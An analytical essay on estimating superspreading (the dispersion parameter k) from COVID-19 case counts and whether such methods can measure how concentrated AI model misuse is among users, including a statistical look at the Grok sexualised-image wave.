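Wegehaupt and colleagues found no significant difference between estimates from contact tracing and those from surveillance data. But most of the surveillance studies they reviewed reconstructed clusters of linked cases rather than measuring how erratically case totals grow. Their pooled figure leaves out Kirkegaard and Sneppen, who gave no sample size, and the review doesn't include Pozderac and Skinner.

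Estimates for the same epidemic make a better comparison. *Monitoring real-time transmission heterogeneity from incidence data* estimates k from case counts for several outbreaks that other researchers had studied using records of individual patients. The table shows both sets of estimates, with 95 percent ranges where available. The last-column entries for Tianjin and Georgia come from the list in the review by Wegehaupt and his co-authors.

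| Epidemic | k from case counts | k from individual records |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, January to April 2020 | 0.19 (0.13–0.26) | 0.43 (0.29–0.67) |
| Hong Kong, January 2020 to April 2021 | 0.16 (0.14–0.19) | 0.20 (0.16–0.25) |
| Tianjin, January to February 2020 | 0.51 (0.16–1.55) | 0.25 (0.13–0.88) |
| Five counties in Georgia, USA, March to May 2020 | 0.023 (0.016–0.031) | 0.32 to 0.49, depending on the county |

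Case counts gave the lower value in three of the four comparisons. The gap is small for the longer Hong Kong period but large in Georgia, where even the lowest county figure, from Lau and colleagues, is 14 times as high as the estimate from case counts. This is weak evidence because the two Hong Kong periods overlap, but it suggests that aggregate methods tend to exaggerate concentration relative to tracing.

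The result also depends heavily on the model. The same paper tried a second model, in which transmission from all the cases in a place rises and falls together from day to day. This gave a k of 1.51 instead of 0.19 for the early Hong Kong counts, and 3.08 instead of 0.023 for Georgia. The second model's k measures variation between days rather than between people, so the two sets of values don't contradict each other. But someone who chose the wrong model would reach the opposite conclusion about whether a few people caused most infections.

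Contact tracing is also imperfect. Endo and colleagues suggest that tracers may miss superspreading events, which would make estimates of k too high. People can usually name the relatives they live with, but not the strangers who stood near them in a bar. The review by Wegehaupt and his co-authors includes a study of Hunan province that found a k of 0.72 for transmission within households, 0.19 for social contacts and 0.14 for contacts in the wider community. Transmission was thus most concentrated in the settings where tracing is hardest. If tracers missed each infection independently and with the same probability, k would stay the same, but missing a larger share of the infections in big events raises the estimate.

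Tracers also have to decide who infected whom. Of the 924 people infected within New Zealand in the outbreak James and colleagues studied, only 17 had a single identified source, 619 had several possible sources, and 288 had none. The team assigned sources at random, giving more weight to those whose dates fitted, and repeated this 500 times. Random assignment probably spreads infections over more people than caused them, which would also raise the estimate of k.

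Estimates of k also depend on how analysts treat people who appear to have infected nobody. The Chinese records that He and colleagues used include 1,241 such people, some of whom may have caused infections that nobody traced. According to a review by Wegehaupt and colleagues, another team analysed the same records with a model that does not rely on this group and obtained a k of 0.37 instead of 0.70.

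Other tracing errors make transmission look more concentrated than it is, because large clusters attract more investigation and are more likely to appear in published studies. A k of around 0.1 for COVID-19 is probably too low as a general figure, and 0.70 may well be too high. Even at 0.70, the top tenth of cases would cause almost 40% of infections.

### Whether differences between counties could explain the American result

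Ives and Bozzuto found that an area's characteristics and the date of its outbreak explain about 70 percent of the variation in early growth between American counties. If places explain most of that variation, Pozderac and Skinner may have mistaken differences between counties for differences between people.

However, the two studies explain different things. Ives and Bozzuto estimated each county's initial growth rate and asked why some rates were higher than others. Pozderac and Skinner measured how erratically cases grew among counties with the same small number of cases. In Ives and Bozzuto's analysis, such erratic growth would mostly make a county's estimated rate less precise. Even if they had explained all the variation in those rates, this would not show that people were equally infectious.

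The variation between counties is also far too small to produce the American result. According to Pozderac and Skinner's formula, the growth rate of counties with a single case has a variance of 0.35 beyond what luck explains. For differences between counties alone to account for this, their average infectiousness would need a standard deviation of 0.59 per day. The whole range of growth rates Ives and Bozzuto found, from almost zero to 39 percent a day, is narrower than that. The variance Pozderac and Skinner measured between counties, 0.0068, is about 50 times too small, and the rough figure of 0.013 from Ives and Bozzuto's range is 27 times too small.

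This comparison has limits, because Ives and Bozzuto studied deaths in much larger outbreaks. If one infection in a hundred is fatal, a county has had about 1,000 infections by its tenth death. At that size, luck and differences between people add only about 0.0005 to the variance of the county's daily growth, so differences between places would seem to matter most however unequal people were. Combining small counties into groups also hides differences between them, so the true variance between small counties could be well above 0.013.

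Some of the 70 percent has little to do with how the virus spreads. Ives and Bozzuto attribute the effect of population size to a bias in their own method, which underestimates growth where there are few deaths. Location was the most important factor, and neighbouring areas resembled each other over hundreds of kilometres. They suggest that public responses or virus strains differed between regions, but did not establish the cause.

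The objection therefore weakens the exact estimate of k but doesn't overturn the finding that infectiousness was very unequal. If small counties differed as much as the shallow slope in the data would require, Pozderac and Skinner's estimate of 0.096 would be too low.

### How the assumed distribution changes the top share

Even an accurate k doesn't determine how much the top few contribute. When Kremer and colleagues switched from a gamma to a lognormal distribution for their records of 795 cases in Rwanda, the proportion of cases expected to cause 80 percent of infections rose from 32 to 39 percent, but the proportion that actually caused 80 percent stayed at about 14 percent. The records for Hong Kong and India show the same pattern.

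This happens because every distribution has to match the same recorded counts but can still imply different underlying tendencies to infect others, which nobody observes. Kremer and her co-authors point out that control measures usually act on those tendencies, since officials have to intervene before they know how many people someone will infect. The estimate that matters most for deciding whom to isolate therefore depends most on the choice of distribution.

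The team also simulated outbreaks with known distributions. Fitting a gamma distribution often underestimated the variance when people's infectiousness varied a lot and did not follow that distribution. Pozderac and Skinner avoid this error because they calculate the variance directly from growth rates. But their top-10-percent share still assumes a gamma distribution, and the lognormal fitted better in the household studies, Hong Kong and India, while the Rwandan records did not clearly favour any distribution. The lognormal estimate of that share for the American data, 61 percent, therefore deserves at least as much weight as the better-known 81 percent.

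## Infecting others and offending repeatedly are different processes

A superspreader turns many other people into cases, whereas a heavy misuser of an AI model commits many acts and may never influence anyone. Suppose one person uses a model to write 500 fraudulent messages and tells nobody. Another makes a single forbidden request and describes it online, and 50 readers each copy it once. The first person committed 500 of the 551 misuse events, or 91 percent, but the second is the superspreader because 50 other people copied the request.

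Pozderac and Skinner's method measures how unequally people turn others into cases. If it worked perfectly on misuse, it would show whether a few people recruit most new misusers, but not whether a few people commit most misuse. The two groups may overlap, since someone who misuses a model often may also talk about it often, but a provider would need separate evidence of that. The provider would also respond differently to each group. Closing the account of someone who misuses the model hundreds of times could prevent hundreds of further events, while closing the account of someone who taught 50 readers to misuse it would prevent few, because those readers have already learned what to do.

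Infecting others and offending repeatedly are easy to confuse because the same k can describe either. Lloyd-Smith (2007) explains in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter* that biologists had long used the negative binomial distribution for counts such as the number of parasites in each animal, before epidemiologists applied it to the number of people each case infects. Misuse events per account are like the parasite counts, and new misusers recruited by each misuser are like the infection counts. A k of 0.1 would mean strong concentration in either case, of misuse events in a few accounts or of recruitment in a few misusers.

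### Why a steady total hides concentration

The growth method assumes that new cases come from earlier ones. In the simplest alternative for misuse, a fixed set of users each misuse the model at their own constant rate, independently of one another. Each user's daily number of misuse events then follows a Poisson distribution.

Take two users who average a and b events a day. To find the probability that they commit exactly n events between them, add up every way of dividing n, with j events from the first user and n − j from the second:

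P(n) = sum over j of (e⁻ᵃ aʲ / j!) × (e⁻ᵇ bⁿ⁻ʲ / (n − j)!)

The binomial theorem reduces this to

P(n) = e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ (a + b)ⁿ / n!

This is a Poisson distribution with mean a + b. Adding more users in the same way gives a total that is also Poisson, with a mean equal to the sum of all their rates. The distribution depends only on that sum, so it is the same whether the users are equally active or one of them accounts for nearly all of the total.

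In the earlier example, 1,000 actors committed 10,000 misuse events in a month. In one case each actor committed ten, and in the other the 100 most active actors committed 91 percent of them. If those counts are average rates, the monthly total is Poisson with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100 in both cases. Every sequence of daily totals also has the same probability in both cases, so no statistical method can use the totals to tell the two cases apart, however many years of data it uses.

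The result still holds if the rates change over time in a predictable way. If total misuse rises by 5 percent a week, everyone may be misusing the model slightly more, or the ten busiest users may account for the whole increase. In both cases, the totals follow a Poisson distribution with the same rising average.

The growth formula gives a definite but wrong answer for such a population. Suppose the users in a market (a country or language group that the provider counts separately) commit Λ events a day in total. The number of new events, ΔI, doesn't depend on the number so far, I, so the growth rate ΔI/I has mean Λ/I and variance Λ/I². The formula multiplies the variance by I, which gives Λ/I, then subtracts the mean growth rate at that value of I, which is also Λ/I. The result is zero, so the method would show no differences between people even if one user committed 99 percent of the misuse.

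An analyst could at least notice that something was wrong, because here the variance falls as 1/I², twice as steeply on logarithmic axes as in an epidemic, and the growth rate itself shrinks as events accumulate.

### What differences between markets can reveal

Totals do give some information about concentration if each market has its own misusers. A market that happens to have two very active misusers will have many more events than one with none. If all misusers are about equally active, markets of the same size will differ less.

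Suppose that misusers turn up independently, so that their number in a market follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν. Each commits a random number of events, X, during the period. The average total is νE[X], where E means the average over misusers. The variance has two parts. Differences in how many events each misuser commits contribute νVar(X), and chance differences in the number of misusers contribute ν(E[X])². These add up to νE[X²], so

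variance of the total / mean of the total = E[X²]/E[X]

Statisticians call this kind of total a compound Poisson variable. Feller's *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications* gives the example of a stone on a riverbed, which the current moves at random moments and by a random distance each time. How far the stone travels depends on how many times it moves and how far it goes each time, just as the amount of misuse depends on how many people misuse the model and how often each one does.

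The ratio is also the average number of events committed by the person behind a randomly chosen event. If three people commit 1, 1 and 10 events, the average person commits four, but the person behind a random event committed 8.5 on average, because the busiest person committed 10 of the 12 events. People who commit no events don't affect the ratio, so their absence from abuse records doesn't distort it.

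Two illustrative calculations show how the ratio responds to concentration. Both assume 1,000 expected misusers and 2,000 expected events in each market.

In the equal population, every misuser averages two events. X is then Poisson with mean 2, so E[X²] is 2 + 2² = 6, and the ratio is 6/2 = 3.

In the unequal population, 90 percent of misusers have a rate of 0.5 and 10 percent have a rate of 15.5. The average is still two, but the top tenth commit about 78 percent of the events. The average of the squared rates is 24.25, so E[X²] is 26.25 and the ratio is about 13. If everyone's rate persisted, closing the account behind a randomly chosen event would prevent about 12 events in the next period, compared with two in the equal population.

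If the misusers' rates have mean m and dispersion parameter k, the ratio is 1 + m + m/k, so the provider can't calculate k from it without also knowing m, the average number of events per misuser. A ratio of 13 and a total of 2,000 events would also fit about 165 misusers who all have a rate of 12. The provider would learn that the typical event comes from a frequent misuser, but not whether there are also hundreds of occasional misusers.

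Comparing successive weeks in one market can't replace comparing markets. If the same people remain active at the same rates, the weekly totals follow a Poisson distribution, so their variance-to-mean ratio is 1 however much the rates differ from person to person.

### How a common shock changes the result

Markets also differ for reasons unrelated to individual misusers, such as a new filter or a news story, which can affect many people in one market at once. If these shocks make the expected number of misusers vary between markets with a standard deviation of 10 percent, they add 0.1² times the expected total to the ratio, or 20 when the expected total is 2,000 events.

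| Expected misusers per market | Activity | Ratio without shock | Ratio with 10 percent shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Equal | 3 | 23 |
| 1,000 | Unequal | 13 | 33 |
| 50 | Equal | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | Unequal | 13 | 14 |

In the large markets, a modest shock raises the equal population's ratio from 3 to 23. The unequal population's ratio is 13 without a shock, so an analyst who ignored the shock would think the equal population was more concentrated. In markets with 50 misusers and 100 expected events, the same shock adds only 1 to the ratio, and the two populations remain easy to tell apart.

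As with the counties in the epidemic data, an influence on a whole group doesn't average out as the group grows. Once a market has about 1,000 expected events, the shock adds as much to the ratio as the difference in concentration between these two populations does.

Small markets therefore give better evidence if there are enough of them. With 20 markets of 50 misusers each, the estimated ratio would typically be off by about a third. That is accurate enough to tell a ratio of 4 from one of 14, but not to measure either precisely.

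But 10 percent is a small shock, since real markets differ in size, language and how long the model has been available. If the expected number of misusers varied by 50 percent, the ratio would rise by 25 even in the small markets, bringing the equal population's ratio to 28. Dividing by the number of users in each market would remove some of this variation, but not the part caused by local events.

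Misusers who act together cause a similar error. If 1,000 equally active misusers arrive in 100 independent groups of ten, the ratio is 21 instead of 3, because each group behaves like a single actor with a rate of 20. The higher ratio is right for an organised fraud ring, which is one actor, but wrong for ten strangers who join in harassing the same person.

### Growth without recruitment

If new misusers keep arriving, using the growth formula can lead to the opposite error, which is to infer superspreading when nobody recruits anyone. Suppose a model is gaining customers so quickly that the number of new misusers rises by 18 percent a day in every market. Each new misuser misuses the model twice on average, all on one day, and then stops. Customers arrive independently and all have the same tendency to misuse the model.

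A market with ten events so far would then have about 1.8 new ones the next day, on average. The variance-to-mean ratio for this population is 3, so the variance of that number is 5.4. The growth rate is the number of new events divided by ten, so its variance is 5.4/100, or 0.054. Multiplying this by ten and subtracting the mean growth rate of 0.18 gives a σ² of 0.36 and a k of 0.09.

These figures are almost the same as Pozderac and Skinner's for COVID-19, which were 0.35 and 0.096. An analyst would conclude that the most "infectious" tenth of misusers cause more than 80 percent of new misuse. In fact, all misusers are alike and none of them causes anyone else's misuse. The estimate comes entirely from people committing more than one event each. (The true figure would be somewhat higher than 0.36, because markets reach ten events on different days and so have different numbers of new misusers.)

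The slope doesn't reveal the error here, although it would with a fixed set of users. New events rise roughly in proportion to past events, so the variance falls approximately as 1/I, as it does in an epidemic. Counting each misuser only once, on the day of their first event, would remove this particular error. But the provider would have to link events to people, and if it can do that, it could directly count each person's events.

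### When unequal habits look like contagion

Greenwood and Yule (1920) studied a version of this problem in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*. They asked why some munitions workers in the First World War had several accidents while most had none. Some workers might have been more prone to accidents from the start. Or all might have started out equally prone, but having one accident might have made the same person more likely to have another. Later statisticians called the first explanation apparent contagion and the second true contagion.

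The table shows the accidents that women making six-inch shells had over five weeks, and the numbers that Greenwood and Yule calculated from two models.

| Accidents | Women observed | Expected if all had equal risk | Expected if risks differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

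Assuming equal risk gives too few women with no accidents and far too few with three or more. The last column fits much better. It shows the negative binomial counts expected if each woman has her own constant risk and these risks follow a gamma distribution. The observed counts imply a k of about 0.96, so the most accident-prone tenth of the women would have about a third of all expected accidents. Greenwood and Yule chose the gamma curve because it was easy to work with and acknowledged that no evidence favoured it over other skewed curves.

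The good fit doesn't prove that the women differed from the start, because true contagion can produce exactly the same distribution. Feller, who had discussed the problem in 1943, explains this using an urn scheme devised by the mathematician George Pólya. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds more balls of the same colour, so each draw makes that colour more likely next time.

In the continuous version, everyone starts with the same risk of one event per unit of time. After time t, someone who has had n events has a risk of

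(1 + dn)/(1 + dt)

where d is the strength of the contagion. Each event raises a person's risk, and time without events lowers it. The counts follow a negative binomial distribution with k = 1/d.

With d = 1, someone who has had three events by time 1 has a current risk of 2, while someone who has had none has a risk of 0.5. The average risks of people with these event counts are also 2 and 0.5 if each person's risk never changes but risks differ from the start, following a gamma distribution with mean 1 and k = 1. Events change people's risk in the first model, but only indicate who had a high risk all along in the second.

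Feller makes the same point about football, where the number of goals per game varies more than it would if the chance of scoring were always the same. Scoring may make a team more likely to score again, or some teams may be better than others. He thought a combination of the two explanations was usually closest to the truth, as Greenwood and Yule did for accidents and disease.

The difference affects what an AI provider can achieve by enforcing early. If a successful first attempt encourages people to continue, blocking first attempts would stop some of them from becoming heavy misusers. The provider would instead have to identify and remove heavy misusers if they differ from the start, because blocking one attempt would not make them less likely to try again.

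The dates of events often help distinguish constant individual rates from contagion. If someone's rate is constant, their events are equally likely to fall at any point in the period, and the total for a fixed group stays level. With most kinds of contagion, events cluster soon after earlier ones and the group's total rises. But in Pólya's version, risk falls between events by exactly enough to offset this, so even complete histories have the same probabilities under both models.

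Testing whether early success leads to further misuse would take an experiment. A provider could apply a filter to a randomly chosen half of accounts and compare how often each half later attempted other kinds of misuse. If early success does lead to further misuse, the filtered accounts should make fewer later attempts. But a refusal might also discourage people for other reasons, so a drop in attempts would not be conclusive.

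The contagion discussed so far happens within one person, whose earlier misuse makes later misuse more likely. To find out whether misuse also spreads between people, a provider would need records showing who saw someone else's misuse before trying it themselves. It could then compare these users with similar users who hadn't seen it.

### The wave of Grok image editing

Misuse sometimes spreads between people. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs and everyone can see the results. In late December 2025, many users began asking it for sexualised images of real women and children.

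Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 65 percent, or about three million in total, were sexualised images of women, men or children.

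The first total covers images of every kind, so it doesn't directly measure how much misuse increased. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing. If that share applied to the whole period before 31 December, there were about 165,000 such images, and sexualised images rose 11- to 18-fold. This range is rough because the three analyses used different definitions and dates.

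There is some direct evidence that users learned from one another. The Guardian reported on a sample of roughly 500 posts, collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, in which users coached each other on what to ask for. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, collected more than 1,600 image requests from a single hour on 7 January and reported in *Grok’d* that over half contained similar or repeated wording.

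Repeated wording could come from many people copying one another or from a few people repeating the same request. CIR found signs of both. It identified very active accounts that made a substantial share of the requests, and it interpreted some of the repetition in requests about men as a sign of coordinated harassment. CIR collected the requests by searching for keywords, which would make the wording look more uniform than it was.

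The timing suggests a third influence, which is a single post with a huge audience. On 31 December, Musk posted an image of himself in a bikini, made by Grok, and Conger and colleagues report that interest in the image-editing feature surged that day. Such a post can bring in thousands of people at once without users recruiting one another. The post need not be misuse itself, so the person who recruits the most misusers may not appear in a count of misusers.

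The two nine-day totals fit either explanation. If the daily number of images had grown at a steady rate over the 18 days, it would have risen by about 34 percent a day, doubling every 2.4 days. A single jump on 31 December, from about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000, would give the same totals. Daily counts could show which happened, because steady growth would mean only a third more images on 31 December than on the day before. The description of a sudden explosion fits a jump better.

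The totals also don't show how many people were involved. Fourteen times as many images could mean 14 times as many users, or the same users each making 14 times as many.

A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), did count users. It sampled about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, after X had limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and announced further restrictions the following week. It found 1,526 conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced one. These came from 839 users, of whom 669 had one case each. The other 170 accounted for 56 percent of cases, and the nine most active for 20 percent.

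These figures give a rough estimate of E[X²]/E[X]. The nine most active users had 309 cases, or about 34 each, and the other 161 repeat users had 548, or about 3.4 each. Treating users within each group as equally active gives a ratio of 8.6, and any differences within the groups would raise it. If all users had the same underlying rate, the ratio would be about 2.3. So the user behind a typical case in the sample was much more active than chance would explain.

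This is evidence that users offended repeatedly, not that they recruited others. It also can't show how concentrated misuse was among users in the original wave, because the restrictions had probably driven away many casual users by February. The sampling may affect the ratio too. Fontana and colleagues usually collected about 20 recent conversations at a time, so a burst of requests from one user could enter the sample together. But they also missed many conversations, which would make repeat users look less active than they were.

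The cases continued throughout the five weeks instead of forming a single spike, and repeat users contributed a substantial share the whole time. When misuse comes from persistent users at a fairly steady rate, daily totals give the least information about how concentrated it is among users.

### What a branching model could estimate

In a branching model, each misuser recruits a random number of others, who may recruit more. Fitting the model to the Grok wave could provide estimates of the average number of recruits per misuser and the dispersion parameter k for recruitment. These could then be used to estimate the share of new misusers brought in by the tenth who recruited the most. The model would not estimate who made the most images.

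The model would need daily counts of accounts making their first such request, rather than counts of images. Even with those counts, comparing markets would work poorly on X, because users in many countries see the same posts. The 16 accounts that CIR could locate among the 20 most active were spread over at least ten countries. As with infections that cross county lines, one person's recruits would be scattered over several countries' totals, which could hide a few very influential recruiters. People drawn in by news coverage or a celebrity's post would need a separate term, since no earlier misuser recruited them. Without that term, the model would attribute their arrival to people who had misused Grok shortly before.

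Links between users would give much better evidence. Because the requests were public, a researcher could check whether an account's first request was a reply to someone else's request or closely copied its wording. Counting how many new requesters each earlier one probably recruited would give the same kind of data as contact tracing. Many links would remain uncertain, because people can copy a post without replying to it.

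In one set of Lloyd-Smith's simulations, investigators often missed people who infected nobody. This made their estimates of k too high, and larger samples didn't correct the error. A study of Grok would overestimate k in the same way if it included only users whose requests others had visibly copied.

In the other set, he kept only outbreaks that had grown to a certain size. The estimates of k were no more biased than in ordinary samples, but the average number of infections per case could be much too high. Researchers would study the Grok wave because of its size, so its average would be a poor guide to how far a typical new form of misuse spreads. To estimate that, they would also need records of the many ideas for misuse that a few people tried and nobody copied.

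Most misuse of AI models happens in private conversations. The provider can see someone's first forbidden request, but usually not the forum post, message or friend that prompted it.

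## How incomplete and uneven reporting distorts the estimate

Providers also miss many forbidden requests. Automatic scanners overlook some, and often only the user sees a private request, so no one else can report it. Counts of disease cases are incomplete too. Pozderac and Skinner cite estimates that testing found only 10 to 25 percent of COVID-19 infections.

Missing events do little harm to the estimate if every event has the same, unchanging chance of being counted. The growth method then makes users look more alike than they are, so a finding of strong concentration would still hold. Other reporting problems have the opposite effect and can make it look as if a few users cause most of the misuse when all users are identical.

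### When every event has the same chance of detection

Suppose each infection has a detection probability p, independent of all the others. If p is a quarter, a county with ten counted cases really has about 40 infected people. Differences between individuals average out more among 40 people than among ten, so growth varies less than an analyst would expect from ten cases. In Appendix C, Pozderac and Skinner derive the variance:

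Var(ΔI/I) = (μ + μ²(1 − p) + pσ²)/I

Here I and ΔI include only detected cases. The first term is the effect of luck, as before. The middle term arises because ten counted cases might represent 30 infected people in one county and 50 in another. It can't exceed μ², which is only 0.03 for the American data. The last term is the effect of differences between people, reduced by the factor p.

An analyst who assumes that every case is detected will underestimate σ². In Appendix D, Pozderac and Skinner assume instead that each case has a 60 percent chance of being detected. Their estimate of the standard deviation σ then rises from 0.59 to 0.75 per day, k falls to about 0.06, and the share of infections caused by the top 5 percent of cases rises from 62 to 74 percent.

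They cite a detection rate of 10 to 25 percent elsewhere but don't use it in the correction. Using it gives a k between 0.010 and 0.025. Even at 0.025, the top 2 percent of cases would cause about 72 percent of infections under a gamma distribution, whereas Lau and colleagues found about 20 percent in Georgia. So at least one of the correction's assumptions is probably wrong. Undetected cases may have been less infectious than detected ones, as Pozderac and Skinner suggest, or some of the variance may have come from the reporting itself.

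Kirkegaard and Sneppen considered what would happen if the Danish counts included only a third of infections. If the true number each day were exactly three times the count, a measured k of 0.1 would mean a true k of about 0.03. In simulations of the more realistic case, where each infection has its own one-in-three chance of detection, a measured k of 0.1 corresponded to a true k between 0.05 and 0.085. Pozderac and Skinner's formula gives a k of 0.033 for the American data at the same detection rate. The size of the correction depends on the model, but both teams find that the true k is lower than the measured one.

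A provider that thinks it catches 40 percent of misuse can't correct its counts by simply dividing them by 0.4 before analysing them. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025) show this in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*. They simulated a series of case counts, deleted 60 percent of the cases at random and divided the remaining counts by 0.4. The corrected counts varied too widely, because dividing by 0.4 multiplies the mean by 2.5 but the variance by 6.25.

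The same shortcut would badly mislead someone using the growth formula. Suppose everyone is equally infectious, with μ at 0.18, and 40 percent of cases are detected. The variance of the growth rate is then 0.199/I. Dividing both I and ΔI by 0.4 leaves the growth rate unchanged, but the analyst now multiplies its variance by a count that is 2.5 times as large. The result is 0.50, and subtracting 0.18 leaves a σ² of 0.32 and a k of 0.10. This is almost exactly Pozderac and Skinner's estimate, from people who don't differ at all. (They did not rescale their counts, so their own result doesn't contain this error.)

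Slater and Bebeziqi also found that missing cases can make transmission look less common than it is. In their model, some cases arrive from outside and the previous period's cases cause the rest. In one of their examples, earlier cases cause 80 percent of new ones. If reports capture 40 percent of cases and the analyst ignores this, their formulas imply an estimate of only 52 percent. Missing reports could likewise make misuse that people copied from one another look as if each person had started independently.

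### Missing events and missing people

If a provider can link events to people, random losses don't affect k. Suppose someone misuses the model ten times a month on average, and the provider detects half of all events at random. The detected events still follow a Poisson distribution, but with a mean of five. Everyone's rate is halved in this way, so the squared mean and the variance of people's rates both fall to a quarter of their original values, and their ratio, k, stays the same.

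Kirkegaard and Sneppen prove this with a generating function, a formula that encodes all the probabilities of a distribution at once. For a negative binomial count with mean m, it is

G(s) = [1 + (m/k)(1 − s)]⁻ᵏ

Detecting each event with probability p means replacing s with 1 − p + ps, which gives

G(s) = [1 + (pm/k)(1 − s)]⁻ᵏ

The formula is the same, with pm in place of m and k unchanged. For example, if m is 2 and k is 0.1, halving detection lowers the mean from 2 to 1 and the variance from 42 to 11, but k stays at 0.1. Lloyd-Smith simulated this kind of loss and found no lasting bias in k, although the estimates became slightly less precise.

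The county data gave a different result because the analyst doesn't know how many people produced the count. In the account data, k stays the same only if the provider also knows about everyone whose events it missed and counts them as zeros.

Abuse records leave out all of those people. Lloyd-Smith found an upward bias from overlooking only 20 or 50 percent of the zeros, and dropping all of them increases the bias, especially when detection is poor. The table shows a population with a mean of two misuse events per person and a k of 0.1. The last column is the k calculated from the mean and variance of reported people alone.

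| Events detected | People with at least one detected event | k with everyone included | k from reported people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 6.9 |

When only 10 percent of events are detected, a very unequal population looks almost equal, because most people in the records have one or two detected events. Lloyd-Smith recommends a version of the negative binomial distribution that allows for missing zeros. This can recover k if the counts follow that distribution, but the estimate then depends on a guess about people who don't appear in the data.

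Lasting differences in how often people's misuse is detected have the opposite effect, making misuse look more concentrated than it is. Suppose a scanner catches 45 percent of misuse in English and 5 percent in a language it handles poorly, and that half of the misusers write in each. If they all misuse the model equally often, those writing in English still account for 90 percent of the reports, and the k for reported events is about 1.6.

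### Detection that changes from day to day

Pozderac and Skinner argue in Appendix D that uneven testing can't explain their result. Their formula depends only on the average detection rate across counties, not on how much the rate varies between them. This is correct if each county's rate stays the same over time. A county that always finds 20 percent of its cases has the same expected growth rate as one that always finds 60 percent, because the detection rate affects new and earlier cases equally and cancels out.

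However, the derivation applies the varying detection rate only to new cases. This amounts to assuming that a county's detection rate today differs from its past rate, so the rate doesn't cancel. If a county normally finds 30 percent of cases but finds 60 percent today, its measured growth doubles even though the virus is spreading no faster. The formula in Appendix D would still hold if every case had its own detection rate, but not if all of the county's new cases that day share one.

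Let r be the day's reporting relative to its usual level, with an average of 1 and a variance of v. If the count eventually includes every case, and each person's infectiousness stays the same from day to day, the variance of the growth rate is about

Var(ΔI/I) = vμ² + [μ + (1 + v)σ²]/I

Changes in reporting therefore add a constant, just as differences between counties do, and also magnify the real differences between people.

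*Development of the United States Environmental Protection Agency's Facilities Status Dashboard* describes American counties that reported few or no cases at weekends and then unusually many on Mondays or Tuesdays. Suppose a county reports nothing on Saturday and Sunday and three days' cases on Monday. Its r is 0 on two days, 3 on one and 1 on the other four, so v is 6/7, or 0.86. The added constant is 0.86 × 0.18², or 0.028.

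Adding this to the 0.0068 that Pozderac and Skinner measured between counties gives 0.035, the constant that would explain why their variance fell too slowly. The close match is partly a coincidence, because only some counties skipped weekends, but weekly reporting plausibly explains part of the slow fall. If every county had reported this way, the true σ² would be about 0.19 instead of 0.35, and k would be 0.17.

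Pozderac and Skinner expected weekly patterns to average out, since counties reach a given number of cases on different days of the week. The patterns do average out in the mean growth rate, but they still increase the variance, because the zeros on Sunday and the jumps on Monday are both far from the mean.

Corrections cause similar jumps. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* notes that American case data were frequently backlogged and corrected, which produced artificial spikes and drops. Pozderac and Skinner excluded counties whose running total ever fell. This removed large downward corrections but not upward ones, so late additions stayed in the data and looked like bursts of infection.

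Methods that use longer records need steady reporting too. *Estimation of the Distribution of the Individual Reproduction Number* (2021) estimates k from case counts and needs a reporting rate that changes little over about three weeks. A provider that updates its misuse scanners every few weeks can't count on such a steady rate. It could keep one scanner unchanged alongside the newer ones and estimate k from that scanner's reports alone.

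### Equal people reported in batches

Batch reporting means filing several reports together because one discovery produced them, such as when officials might test everyone in a care home after one positive result. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* gives an example from the Johns Hopkins database, which Pozderac and Skinner used. For Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the database first recorded a group of probable cases on 12 June 2020 and later spread them over the previous two months. This happened after the period that Pozderac and Skinner studied.

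Kirkegaard and Sneppen warn that correlated reporting could make their estimate of k too low, but they don't estimate by how much. The following calculation, which isn't in any of the epidemic studies, shows that reporting in batches could in principle produce the whole American result.

Suppose every infected person has the same infectiousness, μ = 0.18 per day, and cases enter the count in independent batches of b. The daily count then behaves like the compound Poisson totals described earlier, with batches in place of misusers. Its mean is μI and its variance is b times as large, so

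Var(ΔI/I) = bμ/I

With batches of three, the variance is 3 × 0.18/I, or 0.54/I, close to the value of about 0.53/I that Pozderac and Skinner measured. Average growth is the same as without batches, and the variance still falls as 1/I, the pattern they took as evidence of differences between people. Their method would give a k of about 0.09 even if everyone were equally infectious.

Occasional large batches can have the same effect as batches that all contain three cases, because the effect depends on the average size of the batch that a randomly chosen case belongs to. If nine out of ten batches contain a single case and the tenth contains six, this average is three, although the average batch contains only 1.5 cases.

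Smaller amounts of batching would explain part of the variance. The table shows what would remain of the American estimate.

| Average batch size for a random case | Remaining σ² | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no batches) | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 2.9 | 0.01 | 4 |

At an average of 2.5, k would be 0.41, the same as the pooled estimate that Wegehaupt and his co-authors calculated from other studies, though this match doesn't show that batching explains the difference. The method is sensitive to the average, since raising it from 2 to 2.9 moves k from a value that indicates strong superspreading to one that indicates nearly equal infectiousness.

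Household studies and contact tracing give independent evidence that people with COVID-19 differed in infectiousness, so batches can't be the only explanation in that case. An analyst with only abuse reports would have no such evidence.

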